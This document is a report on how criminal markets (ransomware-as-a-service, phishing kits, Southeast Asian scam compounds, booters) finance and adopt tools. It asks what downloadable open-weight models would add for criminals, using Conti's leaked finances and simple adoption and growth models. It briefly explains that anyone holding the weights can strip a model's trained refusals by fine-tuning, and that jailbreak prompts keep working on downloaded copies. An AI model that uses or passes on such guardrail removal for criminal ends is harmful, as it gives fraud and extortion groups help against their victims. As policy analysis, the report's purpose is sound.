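# How criminal markets finance, adopt and spread AI tools, and what this means for open-weight models

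## Criminal service markets and open-weight models: the basics

In criminal service markets, criminals sell parts of a crime to one another. One seller offers stolen passwords, another extortion software, another imitation bank websites, and a buyer can combine these into a crime without the skills to produce any of them. Police and researchers call this crime-as-a-service. In a review of the first half of 2026, the United Nations' research institute on crime and justice described criminal groups that are running crime-as-a-service more professionally and adopting artificial intelligence (UNICRI, 2026).

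Some AI developers publish models that anyone, including criminals, can download, and nobody can take the copies back. How much this matters depends on how criminal businesses work, what they already buy and what they pay for it. Police, banks and security companies have documented in some detail how ransomware, phishing kit and scam compound businesses work.

### A ransomware attack as a supply chain

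Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Gangs commonly copy the files first and also threaten to publish them.

In 2023 three Americans who worked in cybersecurity, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, attacked several US organizations with the ALPHV BlackCat ransomware. Its administrators gave them the software and a platform for extorting victims in exchange for 20% of any ransom. After one victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, the three men split their 80% and laundered it, according to an April 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice, *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

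This arrangement is called ransomware-as-a-service, in which operators supply the extortion software and affiliates use it to carry out attacks for a share of the ransom. BlackCat's developers wrote and updated the program and ran the websites behind it, while affiliates chose the victims and broke into their systems. The group targeted more than 1,000 victims worldwide. In return for the operators' 20%, affiliates typically got a control panel with updates, troubleshooting tips and announcements, according to Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks*. This is close to what a business gets with a software subscription. Goldberg and his partners had first asked for $10 million, but the ransom was open to bargaining.

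Affiliates usually keep most of the ransom, and are typically promised about 70%, according to *Ransomware*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*. Operators have reason to offer this much because affiliates do the laborious part of the work, stand between the core group and the police, and can move to a competitor if they are disappointed, as some of BlackCat's did. The core group can also employ many people. Conti, a gang whose internal papers leaked in 2021 and 2022, had an estimated 100 members, with teams for software development, recruitment, negotiation and laundering.

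Affiliates need a way into a victim's network, and many buy one. An initial access broker breaks into company systems and sells the entry to others. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian from St. Petersburg, did this for the Yanluowang ransomware group among others, and when a victim paid, he also received a share of the ransom. The US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* puts the victims' actual losses at more than $9 million. Prosecutors identified seven US businesses among the targets, and two victims paid a combined $1.5 million, CyberScoop reported. Access itself costs little. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, by a count from the security firm Darkweb IQ that appears in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. (The Record belongs to Recorded Future, which also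 sells security products.)

Criminals collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, which investigators can often trace from one account to the next, so they use launderers to break the trail. Customers of a service called AudiA6 sent it their stolen coins and received "cleaned" ones within about an hour, for a commission of 3% to 10%. According to Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026), investigators suspect that the service laundered more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025. It relied on thousands of exchange accounts that its operators had opened under stolen or purchased identities. The criminal complaint, as cited by the IRS (the US tax agency), includes an advertisement offering the service for up to 5%, so some customers apparently paid more than advertised.

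Smaller specialists also earn money in these markets. Martino's job was to negotiate with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. The US Department of Justice found that he sold BlackCat his clients' insurance limits and bargaining positions, so the gang knew how much each could pay. Law enforcement has seized $10 million of assets from him.

The rates from these cases give a rough idea of how a $1.2 million ransom is divided. The split between operator and affiliates comes from the BlackCat case, but the amounts for the broker and the launderer are based on prices from elsewhere in the market.

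| Role | What it supplies | How it earns | Sum on a $1.2 million ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access broker | A way into the network | A flat price, sometimes with a share of the ransom | About $1,400, at the 2023 average |
| Operator | Software, brand, extortion platform | A share of the ransom | $240,000 |
| Affiliates | The attack | The rest of the ransom | $960,000 before costs |
| Launderer | Money with a hidden origin | 3% to 10% of what passes through | $29,000 to $96,000, out of the affiliates' part |

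### Phishing kits

Phishing means tricking people into entering their passwords or card details on a fake version of a site they trust. Criminals can buy a phishing kit, a ready-made package of fake pages and tools for collecting what victims enter. The developer who sells the kit keeps the pages current, so the buyer has little to do beyond sending the messages and using or reselling the stolen logins. Buyers now often pay by subscription, which means the seller gets paid whether or not anyone falls for the trick.

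Iron Man, a phishing kit service that Chinese-speaking criminals used until Microsoft took it down in October 2026, shows how complete these kits have become. Subscribers could choose from more than 2,300 ready-made pages that imitated postal companies, tax agencies, banks and traffic-fine offices, with templates for Australia, Japan, India and dozens of other countries (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*).

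One seller can serve many buyers. Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit sold since August 2023, gave thousands of criminals covert access to email and cloud accounts at nearly 100,000 organizations, according to Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption*. It worked even on accounts that require a second proof of identity after the password. A Bitcoin wallet linked to the operation received just over $400,000 in its first months, up to March 2024, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft, Europol take down global phishing as a service network*, which seems modest given how many organizations the kit reached. Buyers could use the access to steal data, divert company payments or plant ransomware. Access brokers also sell stolen logins, so phishing kits often supply the ransomware trade.

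### Scam compounds

A scam compound is a guarded site where many workers, often trafficked, defraud people online. The workers deceive each victim over weeks, usually with a fake romance or cryptocurrency investment, and the compound's income is the money victims send. Chinese syndicates are the main organizers and run the largest sites in border areas and special economic zones of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to United Nations findings reported by the German broadcaster DW.

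Labor sets this industry apart. Some scammers work willingly and others are victims of trafficking, according to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026). The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) described how organized crime groups lure many of the victims with fake job advertisements and then force them to work. By 2026 the office had identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds. Advertisements sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and several other European languages, according to Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026). This shows that the bosses find these language skills scarce.

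The compounds also buy services, relying on recruiters and traffickers for workers, data brokers for information and launderers to move the takings. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, compared the result to "corporate franchising," since the same networks now offer these services across several kinds of crime. Criminal markets that once worked in isolation now share software, methods of reaching victims and laundering channels, according to the UNODC invitation in FCCT's *A new perspective on the criminal ecosystem in Southeast Asia* (2026). This may be why raids have had limited effect. After police cleared the big sites, the scammers moved into villas and other properties, and "none of the operations stopped," according to a UNODC analyst quoted by the Associated Press in Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026).

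### How large the three industries are

Ransomware groups received about $820 million in 2025, counting only payments that Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, could link to them. The total will probably grow as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It raised its 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million in this way, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. Bashir (2026) noted that the current 2025 figure is 8% below the revised 2024 figure, even though claimed attacks rose by half. Only 28% of victims paid, a record low.

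US banks' reports to the Treasury offer a partial check, showing $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). The 2024 total is lower than Chainalysis's, as expected, because it includes only what banks and other firms report. Neither total measures the harm that attacks cause. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what all ransomware groups are known to have collected in the year of the attack.

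The best recent figure for phishing kits is a count of messages. Iron Man and two other platforms, YAM Store and CoGUI, accounted for more than 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers between January and mid-October 2026, and earned their operators tens of millions of dollars. The count excludes people who do not use Microsoft's services, and it does not show how many recipients gave anything away. One seller can also dominate the trade for a time. In mid-2025, Tycoon 2FA was behind about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft sells email and security products, and its figures describe the attacks its own filters caught.

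Scams are far larger in money terms. UNODC estimated in July 2026 that they cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. The estimate covers losses in that region whoever ran the scams, so it includes some fraud unrelated to compounds and omits what the compounds take from Americans and Europeans. UNODC's estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $37 billion, but it covered only East and Southeast Asia, so comparing the two exaggerates the growth somewhat.

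### Open-weight models, closed models and guardrails

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. To run the model, a computer uses these numbers to calculate an answer to a request.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file on its own servers or those of a partner. Users reach the model only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and cut it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Researchers, companies and hobbyists value this because they can study the model, adapt it and keep their data on their own computers. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which a user can rent, while small ones run on a laptop.

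Guardrails are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Training teaches the model to refuse, filters check requests and answers as they pass through the service, and account controls let the developer ban a customer. The filters and account controls are part of the service around the model, so they don't come with downloaded weights. The trained refusals do, but anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove them by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training with a small set of new examples. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and developers use the same technique to make models better at, say, medical or legal text.

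A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its guardrails. It does not change the weights, and it can work on both closed and open-weight models. A closed model's developer may notice the jailbreak in its records, block it and suspend the account, but the same prompt will keep working on a downloaded copy for as long as anyone keeps the file.

A developer can withdraw a closed model but not weights it has already released. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can stop serving it, and every customer loses access at once. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep their copies, and some will share them. A license can forbid criminal use, but it is unlikely to deter criminals. Criminals can also use closed models by opening an account under a false name or stealing someone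 else's, but they keep that access only until the developer notices.

### What a downloadable model could be worth to criminals

Uplift is the extra harm, success or saving that a model makes possible, compared with what its user could do without it. A fraudster who already rents 2,300 convincing fake pages gets little uplift from a model that can write more of them.

Ransomware prices suggest that whether criminals profit from a capable downloadable model depends on more than its ability to write malicious code or find a way into a company, since they can already buy both cheaply. *Ransomware* cites a study of late 2022 and early 2023 in which ransomware sold for an average of $56, and access to a company now costs a few hundred dollars. BlackCat's operators nevertheless earned $240,000 from a single ransom, which suggests that affiliates pay far more for the brand, the platform and the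 support than for the code.

The largest share of the ransom pays affiliates for their own work. To do that work, a model would have to be an AI agent, meaning a model that plans a series of steps toward a goal and carries them out using tools. Such an agent would offer an alternative to the work that earns most of the ransom. However, part of the affiliates' share presumably pays for the risk of prison, and it is unclear how much software would reduce that risk.

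A group also has to reinvest its profits, which means spending them on staff, tools, access or research that raise later profits, rather than on luxuries such as cars and boats. Someone may then turn the result into a product for less skilled buyers, who would rather rent a skill than spend years learning it. Economists use the term commoditization for this process, in which a scarce skill becomes a standard product that many people can buy cheaply. Timing depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that interval, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses, while criminals who want the same ability have to get it through a service that can block them.

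## What criminal groups do with their profits

Outsiders know more about Conti's spending than about any other ransomware gang's. In February 2022, the gang declared its support for the Russian government as the invasion of Ukraine began, and later that month a Ukrainian researcher published about 168,000 of its chat messages, dating back to mid-2020. In them, managers approved purchases and argued about bills, and workers gave Bitcoin addresses for their wages.

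### Conti's payroll and budgets

The ransomware group Conti paid its staff on the 1st and 15th of each month, and most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, according to Krebs on Security (2022), a news site about cybercrime. A manager known as Mango counted 62 employees on July 18, 2021, and 87 on the payroll twelve days later. Coders, testers, server administrators and the hackers who broke into companies each had a department with its own budget and leaders. Negotiators received a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom, according to *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) by Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products. Management fined workers who underperformed and used the money for an employee-of-the-month bonus, which workers could earn for a useful invention.

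In one message to Stern, the gang's leader, Mango set out a monthly salary budget of $146,294 for only part of the gang. It included $97,447 for a main team of 52 people, $23,347 for 16 reverse engineers, $12,500 for a research team of six, $9,000 for four people who gathered information on targets, and $4,000 for a new team of three. About a quarter of the total went to reverse engineering and research.

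Conti's "Reversers" unit, which took finished software apart to learn how it worked, was responsible for finding new flaws in widely used hardware, software and cloud services, Krebs on Security (2022) reported in a companion article. In July 2021 Stern told the unit to start studying Windows 11, which Microsoft had so far released only as a test version. Check Point Research found that Conti's reverse engineers also took apart Maze, another group's ransomware, while Conti was building its own, so the salary budget overstates what the gang spent on original research.

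Conti also spent several thousand dollars a month on antivirus and other security products, partly to protect its own computers and partly to see which products detected its malware. The gang tried and failed to buy licenses for a Sophos product, according to Jones in *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers*, an article that Sophos itself published. It did get Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing a network's defenses that the maker sells only to vetted customers. Conti got around the vetting by having a legitimate company secretly buy the tool on its behalf. It spent $60,000, of which about half apparently paid for the license and the rest went to the company.

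Criminal gangs do not necessarily reinvest their profits where the money would earn the most. Conti was often short of cash despite its large income. In March 2021 its fund for servers, subscriptions and web domains was $1,240 short, and managers sometimes borrowed from one department to cover another's bills. A worker once forgot to renew a domain and feared that the gang had lost control of infected computers as a result. Meanwhile, the leaders were planning a cryptocurrency exchange and a social network for criminals.

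### How much Conti earned and spent

In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the gang's accounts from the chats and Bitcoin's public record of payments. They found 666 Bitcoin addresses in the messages and read the ten messages before and after each mention to decide what the address was for. Most belonged to workers asking for a salary or reimbursement for purchases. The researchers then added up the payments to the addresses, converting each to dollars at that day's exchange rate.

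Income was harder to find, because Conti negotiated with victims on a separate system and few ransom addresses appeared in the chats. In 17 of 32 known Conti ransom addresses, the money was split immediately into two exact shares, most often 20% for the gang and 80% for the affiliate. The researchers searched for other addresses that split payments this way and had passed money on to an address in the chats. To count, an address also had to have received almost all its funds from reputable exchanges or from one large unidentified source that also funded known ransoms. They found 75 likely ransom addresses, which had received $83.9 million. They assigned $57.4 million of this to Conti and the rest to Ryuk, the gang's earlier brand.

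Including ransoms that were already known, Conti's traced income was $77.9 million and its expenses were $31.2 million. Salaries made up $21.9 million of the expenses, repayments $3.8 million, and payments to addresses used for both $5.4 million. Expenses equal 40% of the traced income, but this is not a reliable measure of how much the gang reinvested, because the income includes the affiliates' shares. If Conti had kept only 20% of every ransom, its part would have been under $16 million, about half of what it apparently spent, so either the researchers missed a good deal of income or the gang usually kept more. The researchers say their figures are likely incomplete and note that Chainalysis found $180 million in Conti proceeds for 2021 alone. The salary figure is also doubtful, because one senior manager's addresses received $1.2 million, which looks more like a share of the profits than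 a wage.

Other estimates of Conti's spending are much lower. Deep Instinct (2023), a security company, put salaries and expenses at $140,000 to $165,000 a month, close to Mango's budget for his own teams. The security blogger BushidoToken, in *Lessons from the Conti Leaks* (2022), multiplied 150 members by an average wage of $2,000. BreachQuest, another security company, estimated $6 million a year for salaries, tools and services (Infosecurity Magazine, *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*, 2022). The table compares these estimates with Chainalysis's $180 million, and spreads the expenses reported by Gray and colleagues evenly over the 20 months of chats.

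| Estimate | What it counts | Spending per year | Share of $180 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Instinct | Salaries and expenses | $1.7 million to $2 million | About 1% |
| BushidoToken | Salaries only | $3.6 million | 2% |
| BreachQuest, in Infosecurity Magazine | Salaries, tools and services | $6 million | 3% |
| Gray and colleagues | Payments to workers' addresses | About $19 million | 10% |

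A reinvestment rate would count only spending that raised later profits. None of these percentages measures that, because most of the spending kept the business running at its existing size. No one appears to have reliably measured reinvestment by Conti or any similar group. The closest figure is the budget for reverse engineering and research. If it stayed the same throughout 2021, it totaled about $430,000, or 0.25% of that year's ransoms.

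### Buying undisclosed software flaws

The most expensive tool a gang can buy is a zero-day, which is knowledge of a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. Because no update exists, even careful victims are exposed. *The Conti Ransomware Leaks* (Comeau, 2022) reports that Conti bought one for Internet Explorer 11 in late 2020. Chester Wisniewski, a researcher at Sophos, told Comeau that he knew of no earlier confirmed sale to a ransomware group. This evidence is limited, because the article does not give the price, and its claim that $2 billion passed through the gang's main Bitcoin wallet in two years is far above what other researchers traced.

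The other cases are even less certain. In June 2021 Mango relayed an offer to sell a Windows flaw for $60,000. Varonis' *ContiLeaks* reported that the gang discussed buying it, but Varonis, a security company, could not determine whether it would have worked. A month later the REvil gang used an undisclosed flaw in software from Kaseya, which supplies companies that manage other firms' computers, and infected many of those firms in a single weekend. SC Media's *After a lucrative year, what will ransomware groups do with newfound capital?* says REvil had either found the flaw or bought it.

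Advertised prices are easier to find than evidence of sales. Ransomware gangs could afford up to $10 million for an undisclosed software flaw, and sellers discussed renting flaws to customers with less money, according to Digital Shadows research reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Discuss Leasing Zero-Day Exploits*. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) gives May 2026 asking prices of $105,000 for a claimed flaw in the website software WordPress and $200,000 for one in Microsoft's email server. The flaws in these listings may not exist, and the listings do not show that anyone paid.

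Criminals use undisclosed software flaws, whoever finds them. Financially motivated groups made up nearly a third of the identified actors that exploited such flaws in 2021, according to figures from the security company Mandiant, reported by The Record. But Mandiant also noted that far fewer of these flaws had appeared in criminals' ready-made attack kits since 2015.

Wealth did not make this kind of research easy for Black Basta, a ransomware group that had extorted an estimated $100 million or more by late 2023. Its leaked chats cover September 2023 to September 2024. Keller (2025), in *Black Basta Exposed*, found that the group explored several undisclosed flaws and abandoned most of the work, including an attack on Juniper firewalls that proved hard to finish. Security Boulevard (2025) reported instead that the group "purchased or used" the Juniper attack, so the accounts conflict. The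 group did much better with flaws that were already public. It was exploiting one within two days of adapting published code, and it had its own working attack on another four days after the announcement, which it then offered for sale at $15,000. (Keller's employer, Zafran, sells products for managing such flaws.)

### How reinvested profits add up

A simple model shows why the missing reinvestment rate matters. Call the money tied up in a group's staff, tools and access its capital, and let r be the yearly return on it, so that profit equals r times capital. If the group reinvests a share s of its profit, its capital grows each year at the rate

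g = s × r

Suppose a group has $1 million in capital, earns a 50% annual return (r = 0.5) and reinvests a fifth of its profit (s = 0.2). It makes $500,000 in the first year and reinvests $100,000, so its capital grows by 10% a year (g = 0.1) and doubles in a little over seven years.

As more ransomware victims refuse to pay, the return falls by a larger percentage than ransom income does. Suppose the same group collects $1 million a year in ransoms and spends $500,000 on running costs. If its income drops by 30% and its costs stay the same, its profit falls to $200,000. Then r is 0.2 and growth is 4%, so doubling takes almost 18 years. To keep growing at 10%, the group would have to reinvest half its profit. If its income drops by 50%, it has no profit to reinvest.

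These numbers are only illustrative, but interviews in SC Media from 2021 suggest what might raise or lower s. James Chappell of Digital Shadows pointed out that criminals leave a trail whenever they move money into their own pockets, which gives them a reason to spend it inside the criminal economy instead. However, according to Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, gangs had mostly spent the money on more attacks of the same kind. Affiliates bought more access, and operators paid for support services and for incentives to attract new affiliates. The gangs had little need for research because there were enough poorly defended targets.

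Reinvestment can also benefit competitors. REvil deposited $1 million in Bitcoin on a criminal forum to impress potential recruits and advertised jobs in the same discussion. Applicants posted their contact details publicly, and Conti's recruiters copied the details and sent the applicants job offers.

Cheap AI would change the role of savings in two ways. A newcomer who can use a model for programming or translation needs less capital to start, so savings matter less for entry. But a group with savings can buy more of what it needs alongside the model, including computing power, stolen access and staff to adapt it to the group's work. Which effect is larger depends on what remains scarce. If a model replaces a programmer but not a trusted launderer, a newcomer still has to pay the launderer. Competition between newcomers would also tend to push returns down.

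### When a new tool is worth adopting

A criminal group has reason to adopt a tool when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

N(Δp·V + c) > F + K

N is the number of attempts the group will make with the tool, Δp is the increase in an attempt's chance of success, V is the take from a successful attempt, and c is the cost saved on each attempt. The gains are offset by F, the cost of setting up the tool, and K, the expected loss from being traced or cut off for using it.

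Suppose a fraud group expects to make 1,000 attempts and earns $5,000 from each success. A model raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $5 per attempt, and saves $1 of labor per attempt, so the total gain is $6,000. Suppose also that a closed model costs $1,000 to set up (F) and carries a 30% risk of a $20,000 loss, because the developer may close the group's accounts mid-campaign or give its records to the police. The expected loss (K) is $6,000, which brings F + K to $7,000, so the group does not adopt the model. If an open-weight model costs $5,000 to set up but reduces K to $500, the total is $5,500 and the group adopts it.

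In this example, open weights make a difference only to mid-sized groups. With 100 attempts the gain is $600, too little to justify using either model, while with 10,000 it is $60,000, enough to justify using either. Open weights probably matter more to large groups than the example suggests, because heavy use gives the developer of a closed model more chances to notice misuse. K therefore rises with N for a closed model but hardly changes for a downloaded copy.

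| Term | What changes when the group has the weights |
|---|---|
| N, attempts | The developer cannot limit use, so hardware and staff set the limit |
| Δp, gain in success rate | Higher if a closed model would refuse the work, lower if the open-weight model is less capable |
| V, take per success | No direct change |
| c, saving per attempt | No fee to the developer, but the group pays for computing |
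| F, set-up cost | Usually higher, since the group must arrange hardware and may have to remove the trained refusals |
| K, cost of being traced or cut off | Much lower, though rented hardware can still leave records |

The capability lag can reverse the result. If the open-weight model achieves only half the increase in success, the gain for 1,000 attempts falls to $3,500 and the group no longer adopts it. The calculation must also compare the AI tool with what criminals already use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) notes that new AI tools may cost more than the old ready-made scripts that criminals have built into their businesses. In that case c is negative, and the tool has to raise the success rate enough to make up for the extra cost.

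Conti's purchases fit the rule fairly well. The maker of Cobalt Strike vets its customers, which raised the cost F from about $30,000 to $60,000. A gang that collected millions from single victims could easily afford the difference. A small group could not, but criminals often use stolen copies of the tool, and vetting does little to stop that. Vetting also does little to keep model weights from criminals once the weights are public.

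### The dispute over criminal research

Rich gangs are unlikely to develop their own advanced technology soon, despite Conti's research team and its interest in undisclosed flaws, if Collier and Clayton (2022) are right. In *A "sophisticated attack"?*, they argued that criminals very rarely create new types of attack. Academics, security companies and governments do, because the work takes time, money, expensive equipment and supportive colleagues. Criminal toolmakers mostly copy or buy code, and phishing kits had "barely changed in 15 years." Criminals succeed mainly through business skills such as marketing and customer service. Collier and Clayton also warned that victims, police and security companies all have reasons to exaggerate how advanced an attack was, so vendors' reports about undisclosed flaws call for caution.

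Hughes, Collier and colleagues also argue that criminal start-ups have "no major sources of external capital investment," and that no institutions protect a promising idea until it becomes profitable. A legitimate start-up can lose money for years while investors pay for its research, but a gang has to fund research from its own profits, which is also why the growth model above has no term for outside funding. Because of these limits, many criminal experiments fail before they grow, and truly disruptive inventions are extremely rare.

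The leaks mostly support this side. Conti's reverse engineers studied other groups' software, and Black Basta dropped most of its work on undisclosed flaws but quickly exploited published ones. But Hughes and colleagues wrote about the wider criminal underground and excluded serious organized crime, so their argument applies less directly to a gang with 87 people on its payroll. Conti also appears to have bought the Internet Explorer flaw, which suggests that a rich group can buy research it could not do itself.

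Criminals do not need to do original research to benefit from AI. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals in the underground innovate a good deal in how they use other people's technology, but that almost none of them could build a leading language model. With an open-weight model they do not have to, because its developer has already paid for the training. They still have to adapt the model and fit it into a working business, which is the kind of work these groups already pay for.

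## How criminal tools turn into cheap services

In the 1980s, people who broke into computers usually wrote their own tools. By the 1990s, beginners were borrowing tools that they barely understood. A market for such programs later developed, but they were still hard to use, and Hughes and colleagues describe how this created a second market for help with setting them up and running them. As the tools became better and more alike, their makers found it more profitable to charge customers for access and support together, without giving them the program itself.

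Ransomware developed in a similar way. When it became a large business in the late 2010s, much of its software resembled banking malware that had been around for nearly a decade. According to RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from a British security think tank, the change was in how the gangs did business. They moved from targeting individuals to targeting organizations that could afford larger ransoms, cryptocurrency made it easy to collect the money, and specialists took over separate parts of the work.

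### Why rent out a tool instead of using it

Suppose a developer has a tool that gives each attempt a 1% chance of bringing in $5,000, and has time for 100 attempts a month. The expected income is $5,000 a month, but in more than a third of months every attempt will fail. Renting the tool to 40 customers for $500 a month each would bring in $20,000, or $15,000 after $5,000 in support costs. The customers are less skilled and succeed half as often, but with 100 attempts each they can still expect $2,500 a month, five times the rent.

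The developer earns more because customers put in their own time and find their own victims, sometimes in countries or languages the developer doesn't know. Customers also bear the risk of failure, as they do with phishing kits. Sellers of online attacks keep the subscription fee even if the attacks don't work, according to *Exploring and Estimating the Revenues of Cybercrime-As-Service Providers* (Smirnova and Holt, 2024).

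*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), by Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, compares sellers of phishing supplies to the merchants of the Klondike gold rush. More than 100,000 people set out for the gold fields after 1897, and fewer than 4,000 found any gold. The paper puts average spending at $1,000 per prospector, which would make the total about twice the $50 million that the gold was worth. Merchants in Seattle alone sold the prospectors more than $25 million of goods. Someone who has lost money on phishing may likewise do better selling supplies to people who still expect to get rich from it.

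Renting out a criminal tool is less attractive to the seller when customers would compete for the same victims. Only one thief can empty a bank account, and an undisclosed software flaw loses value as more attackers use it, because the software's maker becomes more likely to notice. Someone who has access to an account or knows of a flaw usually does better to exploit it privately or sell it once at a high price. Renting out a tool also doesn't necessarily protect the seller from the police, who may find it easier to go after one supplier than thousands of customers.

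### Six stages in the growth of a crime

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats new types of cybercrime as start-up companies and proposes a six-part framework, which Hughes and colleagues present as stages. A crime first needs preconditions, such as a technology or payment system that makes it possible. Newcomers must overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill. They then look for paths to scale and run into bottlenecks that slow their growth. Weak defense lets the crime keep growing until it reaches saturation, for instance because too many criminals are competing for the same resources.

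Attack-for-hire websites, known as booters, went through all six well before generative AI. They sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working.

Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, were able to emerge because attackers could use badly configured machines across the internet to multiply their traffic, and because there were plenty of customers, such as gamers who wanted to knock opponents offline and teenagers who wanted to disrupt online exams. Operators could take payments through PayPal and advertise on Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that many customers also wrongly believed booters were legal.

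Both customers and operators could enter the market easily. A customer needed a few dollars and a target, and the operator handled the technical work. Many operators had started as customers. Operators didn't need their own attack equipment, because they could resell capacity from larger booters.

Criminal services grew mainly through subscriptions and reselling. One service, Webstresser, had more than 151,000 registered users and was suspected of over four million attacks in three years. Customers paid in advance, which helped operators grow without outside investors.

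Smirnova and Holt estimated the revenue of 42 booters from their advertised prices and numbers of customers, and also cited two earlier estimates. The table converts the earlier monthly figures to yearly ones.

| Period | Services studied | Estimated revenue per operator, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One booter | About $93,000 |
| 2015 | Prices from 63 sites, customer numbers from six operators | $44,000 to $65,000 |
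| 2019 to 2020 | 42 booters, using medians | $9,000 to $30,000 |
| 2019 to 2020 | The same 42, using averages | $60,000 to $238,000 |

In the 2015 data, subscriptions cost between 19 cents and $14.99, averaging $4. Only the averages in Smirnova and Holt's estimates are far higher than earlier ones, although they describe their estimates in general that way. A single booter with 301,097 reported clients raised those averages, and the medians suggest that a typical operator earned less than the 2015 estimate. All these figures are uncertain because nobody knows how many registered users paid or which subscription they chose. The figures also exclude the operators' costs.

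Booters ran into problems with advertising, payments and labor. Hack Forums closed its booter section in October 2016 and banned the advertisements, which scattered customers across separate chat channels. In 2017 PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters. Booter revenue fell sharply, and operators switched to cryptocurrency. Smirnova and Holt note that operators worried more about losing their payment channels than about the police. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found in *Cybercrime Is (Often) Boring* that such services also depend on tedious maintenance by poorly paid workers, who sometimes burn out and quit.

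Defense was weak partly because the victims and offenders were spread across many countries. Large websites could pay companies to filter out attack traffic, but home connections and small servers were often unprotected. Some inexpensive measures helped for a while. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for attack services that the services were illegal. Attacks on the UK stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

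Saturation is harder to date. By late 2022 two booters accounted for more than half of the attacks the services reported, and none of the smaller ones that opened afterward gained a significant share. Customers could easily switch after a failed attack, which made it hard to raise prices. Hack Forums users had also begun to lose interest in booters and move toward fraud and small scams.

### Why criminals have trouble trusting what they buy

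A buyer of criminal goods usually cannot inspect them first, and cannot go to court if they turn out to be worthless. Economists call a market with this problem a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. In the standard example, quality q varies evenly between 0 and 1, sellers will accept any price above q, and buyers will pay up to 1.5q. Every item could therefore be sold if buyers could see its quality. But if they can't, only sellers with quality below p will sell at a price p, so the average quality on sale is p/2. Buyers will pay 1.5 times that, or 0.75p, which is less than the asking price whatever p is, so nobody trades.

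Herley and Florêncio argued that the chat rooms where criminals traded stolen cards in the 2000s were close to this. Many participants were "rippers," who took payment and delivered nothing, or sold the same card to several buyers. In one study they cite, 22% of the card numbers posted in a chat room failed a basic arithmetic check that every real card number passes. Buyers of software faced a worse problem, because a phishing kit could secretly send the logins it stole to its author.

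The two researchers called the resulting loss a "ripper tax" and illustrated its size with a calculation. Suppose a working card number brings the buyer $35 of fraud on average, after the bank has blocked most attempts. It sells for $3.50, and buyers want to double their money before they take the risk. If q now stands for the share of cards that rippers sell, then

35 × (1 − q) − 3.50 = 3.50

so q is 0.8, meaning that four out of five cards are worthless. When buyers purchase 1,000 cards at this price, the rippers collect $2,800 and the honest sellers just $700. This is only an example, because none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a single completed sale, so nobody could measure the real rate.

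They concluded that anyone with valuable goods would avoid open markets. A thief who can empty accounts, or knows someone trustworthy who can, has no reason to sell a $2,000 account for 50 cents. Goods on open sale therefore tend to be easy to get and hard to turn into money, while successful criminals work in closed groups whose members have learned to trust each other. Adding up advertised prices can therefore badly exaggerate the size of the market. In 2008 the security company Symantec estimated the potential value of the stolen cards it saw advertised at $5.3 billion, though the sellers were asking only $163 million.

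This argument is stronger for stolen cards than for software services. A card loses its value once someone has used it, while software costs almost nothing to copy, so a low rental price doesn't necessarily mean the tool is useless. A subscription can also give the seller a reason to be honest, because a disappointed customer won't renew. Some booters also offered free tests, though fewer did in 2019 and 2020 than in earlier years.

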